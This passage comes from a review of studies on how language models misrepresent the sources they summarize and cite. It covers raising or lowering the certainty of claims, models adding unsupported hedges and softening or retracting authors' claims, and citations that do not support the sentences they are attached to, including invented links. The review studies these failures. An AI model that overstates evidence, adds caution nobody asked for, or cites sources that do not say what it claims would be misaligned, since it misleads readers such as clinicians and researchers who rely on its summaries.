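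The alternative is to check a summary against the evidence in the paper. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well papers' claims match their evidence. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. Eight language models picked out the passages, tables and figures in the body of each paper that were relevant to each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments, which raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

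The score responds to both the strength and the scope of a claim, as an example from James and colleagues shows. They took a paper on how training changes a model's numerical representations of sentences and wrote several versions of one of its claims without changing the evidence. A version that said "we formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin scored 0.85, because the paper contained measurements and plots but no proof. A version that began "our observations suggest" and called the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

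Judging whether a claim overstates its evidence is much harder than checking the tense of a verb. Two researchers with doctoral-level training rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, which is decent but rests on a small sample. James and colleagues also gave other models the claims and the evidence and asked for a score. The best reached an agreement of 0.49 with the reference scores, which also came from language models, and a small model trained for the task reached 0.58. *RIGOURATE* shows that papers can be checked against their own evidence, but its main text gives no overall share of overstated claims, so it does not establish how often papers overstate their findings.

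The authors' wording is therefore the more practical standard for measuring models. Coders can apply it consistently, and it correctly attributes an inflated abstract to the authors rather than the model. It is less suitable as a goal for a research assistant, because users usually want to know what a study found, not how its authors phrased it. Holding a summary to the evidence serves those users better, but it requires the assistant to review the paper, and an assistant that corrects a paper without telling the user may correct it wrongly.

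A summary can resolve part of the conflict by attributing the conclusion to the authors, as broadly as they state it, and then separately adding the limit from the body of the paper that the conclusion leaves out. For dulaglutide, the summary would say that the investigators found the drug superior to placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, and that they enrolled only youths with a high body-mass index. A reader can check both statements. An assistant that has read only the abstract can't add a limit that appears only in the full text.

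## How often do models make a claim sound more certain?

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models change the certainty of what they rewrite. It opens with a radiologist's note about an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone on a chest X-ray. The radiologist named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations, but when Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease. The paraphrase has the same scope as the original, since it covers the same patient and observation, but it makes a stronger claim. A doctor who relied on it might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

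### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose a function $c$ gives the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the change is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion (CD) in a set $D$ of such pairs as the share of pairs in which certainty changes at all:

$$\text{CD}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_o, x_M) \in D} \mathbf{1}[\delta(x_o, x_M) \neq 0].$$

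They also count increases and decreases separately. A barely noticeable shift counts as much as a "may" that becomes an "is".

In practice $c$ is hard to compute for one text alone. The researchers tried older classifiers that score each sentence's certainty. These detected losses of certainty but barely detected gains, because most sentences already scored near the maximum. When "suggested" became "strongly support" in one sentence, a classifier's score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999.

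They therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The texts were labeled "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which was the original, and the model chose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because models sometimes favor a text for its position. If both answers favored the same text, they used the milder answer. If the answers favored different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

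The texts were 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a dataset that matches findings in scientific papers with news coverage of them, and 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. The researchers picked half of the radiology sentences for their uncertain wording, so the radiology results don't describe typical reports, which mostly state plain observations. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient.

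### What low agreement among annotators means

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of 240 pairs. Each person judged 20 pairs, so each pair received about eleven judgments. Agreement among the participants was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier studies in which people labeled certainty.

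One person's rating of one pair is therefore weak evidence, but an average over many people is more reliable. The researchers compared ratings from each annotator and from the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, with the average of the other annotators' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.47 for the judge and 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge is thus a better guide to readers' average opinion than a random reader is, although a correlation of 0.47 still leaves plenty of disagreement. All 240 pairs appear to come from the scientific tasks, so there is no comparable check of the judge on radiology text.

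Low agreement casts more doubt on the total number of changes than on their direction. If readers can't agree whether two sentences differ, the total depends on how small a difference the judge will report. Random errors also raise the total, because any verdict other than "no clear difference" counts as distortion. But they should add about equally to increases and decreases. In an early test with simpler instructions, the judge reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. Nine of those changes were increases, but 13 changes are too few to show whether the judge tends to report increases.

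The total depends heavily on how large a change must be to count. In the news task, 44% to 75% of rewrites changed certainty, depending on the model, but only 4.3% to 15.6% did when counting just the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different. Four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases as clear decreases. An older classifier also gave lower rates than GPT-5.4 mini, at 29% to 42% for news rewriting and 6% to 13% for radiology paraphrases, but classifiers of its type tend to miss increases.

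### Results for single sentences

The first five columns of figures show the percentage of outputs whose certainty changed in either direction. The last two show the number of increases for each decrease.

| Model | Average of the four tasks | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
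|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0 | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Belem and colleagues report that most models raise certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lower it. That fits Qwen, Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on radiology. Llama was balanced on science and lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology.

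Llama's result is surprising because the same model widened far more conclusions than any other in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can be very prone to widening claims without being equally prone to making them sound more certain.

One source sentence said that the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" a significant factor in decisions about antibiotics, and Claude Haiku wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Another rewrite made a finding sound less certain by replacing "shown" with "the results suggest".

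Models might raise certainty more often than they lower it simply because a hedged sentence has more room to become more certain than less. To test this, the researchers ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter, which has as much room to fall as the bottom has to rise. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences. The models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain sentences. For example, Gemini changed "we show" to "our analysis proves".

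Shortening explains part of the effect, because shorter sentences often drop hedges. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

Science journalism often uses firmer language than research papers, so the models may partly have been imitating it. The judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of the news sentences that journalists wrote about the SPICED findings, about half the lowest rate among the five models. The comparison is not controlled, because the models had only one sentence and a short instruction, while the journalists had their own editorial aims and may have known more about the research. Belem and colleagues also kept only findings whose news version annotators had rated a close match, which may have excluded some of the journalists' larger changes. A fair test would give people and models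 the same sentences and instructions.

### Larger models

The five models in the table are mostly small or old, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models. The table below splits the results into increases and decreases, with decreases calculated as the total minus the increases.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: raised | Radiology paraphrase: lowered |
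|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

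When writing news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of claims less often than the smaller Haiku (55.7% of rewrites versus 74.8%), almost entirely because it raised certainty less often. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, changing certainty in 46.1% of news rewrites compared with 44.3%. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when writing news, but mostly raised it when paraphrasing radiology.

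### Whole documents

Because a research assistant usually works from more than one sentence, Belem and colleagues had the original five models rephrase 500 academic abstracts and summarize each in one sentence. The abstracts dated from 2020, so their authors almost certainly wrote them without a chatbot. The judge matched each claim in the original with its counterpart in the new text, if there was one, and then compared their certainty.

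Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the matched claims changed in certainty, depending on the model. That share is lower than for single sentences, but the changes were much more likely to be increases, with 3.1 to 11.3 for every decrease. Even GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in single scientific sentences, mostly raised it in the matched claims. Claude Haiku made 21.0% of the claims more certain and about 2% less certain.

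In the findings sections of 800 radiology reports, only 2.0% to 5.0% of the comparisons showed a change in certainty, and Llama again lowered certainty slightly more often than it raised it.

These results come closest to ordinary use of a research assistant, but they are less well supported, and the researchers call them initial evidence. Nobody compared the document judge with independent human annotators. The researchers checked its radiology version on 160 constructed pairs, but they had also used those pairs to refine its instructions. They did not run this check on the version for abstracts.

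### Repeated paraphrasing

An automated system may summarize a page, summarize its notes and then rewrite the result for a report. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

Almost all the change in certainty on scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but on radiology sentences, the share with raised certainty kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences with lowered certainty stayed nearly flat for every model.

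One sequence went from "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" and then to "are present". No single step changes much, but the last version reports as fact what the radiologist had only considered possible. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models had more of them to remove. The researchers offer this as a possible reason for the difference.

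Longer chains can make some texts less certain. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence, so assertive texts became less assertive. In a separate chain starting from a short news article, only about 9 of 26 marked details survived, and the hedges were among the first to disappear. The two studies are compatible, because a heavily hedged radiology sentence becomes more certain as it drifts towards moderate confidence.

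### When models add doubt

A model can also misrepresent its source by making a well-supported claim sound doubtful. Liao, Huang and colleagues studied this with much newer models in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026). They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". They gave the model only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from.

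The study defines defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the material the model received. Another model labeled each sentence by comparing it with that material. A sentence that repeated a limitation from the material, such as a rival method doing better on one dataset, was a "grounded limitation" and did not count. A sentence counted if it raised a doubt that the material lacked, said that the results did not establish something, or restricted a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. The labeling model caught 97% of the defensive sentences that the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 6% of planted claims and genuine limitations.

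The researchers also tracked each of the authors' claims. They counted a claim as "softened" if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as "retracted" if the revision said that the claim did not hold as stated or that the results had not shown it.

| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | | |
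| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The original paragraphs averaged 128 words, so GPT-6 Astra added roughly one unsupported qualification to each. The number of qualifications depended heavily on the request. When the researchers asked the models only to polish a paragraph, all 12 stayed near the authors' level, including GPT-6 Astra at 0.03. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, brought back about 80% of GPT-6 Astra's qualifications. Asking it to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most.

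The rest of a paper can justify a qualification that the paragraph itself doesn't support. Two doctoral students therefore read the full papers and independently judged changes that models made when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. Of 60 unsupported qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant (not wrong, but adding nothing for a careful reader), 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

The students judged GPT-6 Astra's changes to the authors' claims more favorably. They agreed that 48 of the 58 claims they checked had changed, and both judged 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. In one unnecessary case, the authors had used readability scores to confirm that one journal's plain-language summaries simplified more than another's. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The students classified far fewer changes as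 retractions than the automatic tracker did, so the retraction rates in the table may be too high.

Liao and colleagues also asked the models to write new paragraphs from a sheet of facts about a paper's methods and results. This task is closer to what a research assistant does, and the instructions did not mention reviewers. Most models added few unsupported qualifications, but GPT-6 Astra put at least one in every discussion paragraph.

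Too much caution is bad for readers. Four doctoral students rated GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs at 4.35 out of 5 for how certain the authors seemed, and the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns at 3.38. They also found the cautious versions harder to read. Two AI reviewers preferred the cautious versions, and the overall scores they gave fell by 0.82 points out of 10 when the researchers removed only the unsupported qualifications.

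### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Belem and colleagues asked for rewrites that kept the original meaning, and counted changes towards both more and less certainty. Liao and colleagues mainly asked for text that could withstand criticism, which encourages changes to the claims themselves, and reported only changes towards caution. They found that polishing adds no qualifications, but they do not report how often it made claims stronger, so their result does not show that polishing preserves certainty.

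The studies' results are consistent where they overlap. In the news task, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while the Claude models raised it more often. Later models in GPT-5.4's series became very cautious, while newer Claude models added few qualifications in the revision task. Models from different developers may therefore err in different directions. But Belem and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so nobody has measured whether these newer models make claims sound more or less certain in an ordinary summary.

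### How certain wording changes beliefs

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such wording affects readers. In this preregistered experiment, 304 people in the United States judged factual statements and matters of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each, and then judged the statement again. The researchers kept the content of each response the same but gave it one of three tones. A hedged response used phrases such as "I'm not sure", an emphatic one used words such as "undoubtedly", and a plain one used neither.

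Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Plain responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, while emphatic responses had no clear effect on whether people changed sides. Wu and colleagues compared plain and emphatic wording only with hedged wording, so it is less certain that emphasis weakens a plain statement.

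In this experiment, plain answers changed beliefs more than hedged ones, but emphatic answers did not change them more than plain ones. It therefore only partly supports the claim that Belem and colleagues cite it for, that more confident answers change beliefs more. The difference between hedged and plain answers matters more for summaries, because a model that turns "may be" into "is" removes a hedge without adding emphasis. However, the hedges in the experiment expressed doubt about the AI's own answer, and "I'm not sure" probably puts readers off more than a "may" that comes from the study being summarized. The AI was also always right on the factual statements, so moving towards its answer made people more accurate.

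Readers in other settings also seem to find claims more credible without hedges. Peters and colleagues found that people considered hedged conclusions slightly less credible than unhedged ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that readers rated texts as more credible after AI had relayed them 100 times than in their original form, even though readers remembered fewer facts from the relayed versions.

Readers may infer a stronger claim than a source makes, even when its wording is careful. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* describes a study by Adams and colleagues in which readers did not consistently distinguish such statements of association from conditional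 claims, which use "may". A summary that changes "is associated with" to "may cause" changes the source's claim, but many readers may believe the same thing either way. Changing "may cause" to "causes" is more likely to alter what they believe.

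## How often do cited pages support the sentences that cite them?

Because a search assistant chooses its own sources, it can cite a dead link or the wrong page as well as paraphrase a source inaccurately. Audits of these systems usually report a single support rate that doesn't separate these errors.

In an early audit in February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers, and 34 people judged the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision). Recall ranged from 68.7% for Perplexity to 11.1% for YouChat, which often gave no citations. Bing Chat had the best precision, 89.5%, but the lowest ratings for usefulness, partly because it copied its sources closely even when they didn't address the question. For example, when asked whether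 cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. Liu and colleagues do not report partial support separately, so it is unclear how many failures were paraphrase drift.

### Working links and unsupported facts

Newer audits cover deep research systems, which search the web in many steps and write long cited reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in this role with a pool of 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with the pages it cited, and checked whether each link opened. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates.

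All figures in the table are percentages. The second column gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
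| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
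| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

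For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of the cited pages were relevant and 47.7% supported the facts. If both tests covered the same citations, at least 46.0% of the citations, or 88% of the model's failures, led to a relevant page that did not support the sentence. For the other frontier models, that minimum ranges from 63% to 82% of failures. These failures include paraphrase drift, but its share is unknown because Onweller and colleagues gave a score of zero whether the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it, or left the judge uncertain, and they publish no breakdown.

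Several choices in the method probably lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. If a model puts one citation after three sentences, all three are checked against that page, including any opening remark the citation wasn't meant to cover. The judge also looked at one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two pages together would fail on both. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect where they put their citations.

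The judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a limit for the judge of facts. If the same limit applied, claims supported only further down a long page would have counted as failures. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often its decisions matched people's.

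The number of questions is also unclear. Every figure in the "cited report produced" column is a multiple of 1/30, and several cannot come from 130 questions, so each model may have answered only 30.

### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues noticed that the companies whose models cited most tended to have lower factual scores. With only three companies, that could easily be a coincidence, so they varied how many tool calls (requests such as a web search) two models could make, from 2 to 150. The table shows percentages of citations.

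| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page relevant | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: page relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 45.9 | 92.3 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 43.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 96.5 | 38.0 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 35.5 | 97.9 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 37.2 | 100.0 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 99.2 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 57.9 |

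GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22, though the pages stayed relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

That is plausible, but a longer search may also produce a longer report. If longer reports have more uncited sentences before each citation, the program's rule would lower the score even if the model handled its sources just as well. More searching could also lead a model from simple facts to claims that are harder to support. The paper doesn't give report length or the number of citations at each depth, so readers can't rule out either explanation.

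The starting scores may also rest on very few citations: 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but no more than 37.2% in this experiment when allowed 70 or more, so the questions or settings must also affect the score. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because both models show it, but its size is unreliable.

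### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, probably reach more people than any deep research system. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with all the pages its overview cited.

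| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS; no cited page mentions AXS |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; a cited page explains that it loops around without entering orbit |
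| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one cited page dates it to 2023 and another to 2024 |

The headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims, about one in nine, is the sum of the last three rows. "Vague" claims count as supported, although the category covers claims that are more specific than their source, and the Oscars example is plainly paraphrase drift. Counting vague claims as unsupported would raise the figure to 15.4%.

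Other choices make the unsupported share too high. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites, so a claim from a YouTube video could look unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported, the unsupported share would be about 5.3%. Weather answers also scored badly because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers read them. Two annotators agreed with the verifier on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

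In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support in September 2026. They asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. The cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements they could check. Correcting for errors made by their verifier, HallOumi, raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

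Xu and colleagues had found 94.8% of claims supported for health topics. The gap between about 95% in spring and 57% in autumn is odd for the same product. Google may have changed the product in between, but the audits also differ in almost every other respect.

Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words. But complexity made only a modest difference within HealthBench. HallOumi rated 52.2% of statements as supported on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for that statement. HallOumi is also stricter than human coders, rating 54% of a sample of 100 statements as supported, compared with their 67%. But even the human coders found no support for a third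 of the statements, so HallOumi's strictness can't explain the whole gap. Nobody seems to have applied both methods to the same overviews, which would show how much of the gap comes from the methods.

Agnoli and colleagues do not say how many of the unsupported statements overstated the cited page and how many had nothing to do with it. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians, and overviews without any citations did about as well as the rest, so a low support rate doesn't show that the answers are wrong. One explanation they offer is that the system chooses citations after it has the answer, which amounts to post-rationalization.

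### Claims with nothing to check

Some claims can't be fully checked against cited pages. In the health overviews, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Another 10.9% cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't open and had no support in the other cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues left both groups out of the support rate. Overviews without any sources were most common for high-risk questions, at 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

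Dead links used to be a much larger problem. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models with SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, collects answers with sources and checks each statement against all the sources in the answer. For the four models without web access, only 41% to 69% of links worked, and the sources supported 14% to 42% of statements. The Internet Archive had copies of at most 6.5% of a sample of the dead pages, so the models had probably made up most of the addresses.

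GPT-4 with web search gave working links 99.2% of the time, and its sources supported 69.4% of its statements. But it gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. If the 69.4% figure includes those answers, and they were about as long as the others, they would account for roughly two-thirds of the unsupported statements, making missing citations a much more common problem than bad paraphrases. The study counts dead links and unsupported statements separately, but it does not distinguish overstatement from the other ways a page can fail to support a claim.

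The verifier in SourceCheckup was itself GPT-4. It agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources, slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. A later version of the study covered seven models. It found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported, according to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).

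Deep research systems and chatbots with search still sometimes cite invented web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the links they cite are invented. It also warns that audits overstate support rates when they assume that every cited page exists.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search engines and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. It measured the share of citations that were accurate and the share of relevant statements that no listed page supported, whether or not the statement had a citation. With GPT-5 Deep Research, 79.1% of citations were accurate and 12.5% of relevant statements were unsupported. Citations from YouChat's research mode were nearly as accurate, at 72.3%, but 74.6% of its relevant statements were unsupported.

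Some of the *DeepTRACE* figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research reports averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three or four per report. Yet 97.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements per report supposedly had no support in any listed page. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives two figures for the citation accuracy of Gemini's research mode, 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. The judge's decisions correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

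Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15% of the pages and excluded them from the calculations that needed a page's text. They don't separate the remaining failures into citations of the wrong page and claims that overstate what the page says.

A claim may also have a good source that the reader never sees. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citations placed right after a claim accounted for the largest share of supported claims, 30% to 46%. Many other claims were supported only by pages that the system had found in its search but never cited. An audit of cited pages alone would count these claims as unsupported, which is fair from the point of view of a reader who has no way to find the evidence.

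### How many failures are paraphrase drift?

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) comes closest to an answer. It tests three models on unsolved questions in biomedical research, checking whether each work they cite exists and then how well it supports the claim. Nearly all the works cited by two of the models existed, but many of those cited by GLM-5.1 did not. Of 4,649 citations to real works, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong work. When another model judged the citations, the share pointing to the wrong work was 10.6%.

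About three-quarters of the citations that did not fully support a claim led to a work that supported part of it. That group should contain most of the paraphrase drift, such as sentences that drop a "may", but it will also contain other problems, such as sentences that add a second, unrelated fact.

The AI Overviews data suggest a smaller share. Among the unsupported claims, 63% had no counterpart in any cited page and 24% contradicted one. If the "vague" claims also count as failures, in 46% of all failures a cited page addressed the claim but either contradicted it or supported it only in broader terms. That is a rough upper limit on the share of failures due to paraphrase drift in those overviews, and it includes some contradictions that arose only because a page had changed.

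Some older evidence also shows how citations can fail when the sources are real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes an analysis by Shao and colleagues of STORM, an academic forerunner of today's deep research systems. About 85% of STORM's citations supported the sentences they were attached to. The rest failed mainly because STORM paraphrased the sources inaccurately or made connections between facts that the sources did not make.

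Paraphrase drift is therefore probably a large part of the problem in systems that search the web, where invented pages are now fairly rare. But none of these audits counts dropped hedges or overbroad conclusions separately, so a more exact estimate would be a guess.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table shows why the results for AI Overviews (89%), GPT-4 with search (69%) and GPT-5.4 (48%) can't be used to rank the three systems by reliability.

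| Study | What is judged | Compared with | If the page supports only part | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence | All pages cited for it, together | Unsupported | 51.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 with search | Statement | Each page cited anywhere in the answer | Judge decides yes or no | 69.4% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 Deep Research | Citation | The cited page | Judge decides yes or no | 79.1% |
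| Xu and colleagues | Single claim | All pages cited anywhere in the overview | Supported, if the page is merely less specific | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statement | Pages cited for it | Verifier decides yes or no | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |
| Onweller and colleagues, frontier models | Sentence and one citation | That page alone | Unsupported if a fact is absent or uncertain | 38.9% to 76.8% |
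| *OpenBioRQ* | Citation of a real work | The cited work | Separate category | 37.4%, or 84.1% with partial support |

In the last row, counting partial support more than doubles the rate for the same citations. Some researchers count it. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, reports a "supported" rate that includes partial support, and its instructions to the judge define partial support to include claims that overstate the paper. Under that rule, a model could overstate every finding it cites and still get a perfect score.

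If one of four facts in a sentence is unsupported, the sentence fails when scored as a whole but scores 75% when split into four claims. Scoring whole answers is stricter still. Wu and colleagues found support for 69.4% of statements from GPT-4 with search, but only 54.3% of its answers were fully supported.

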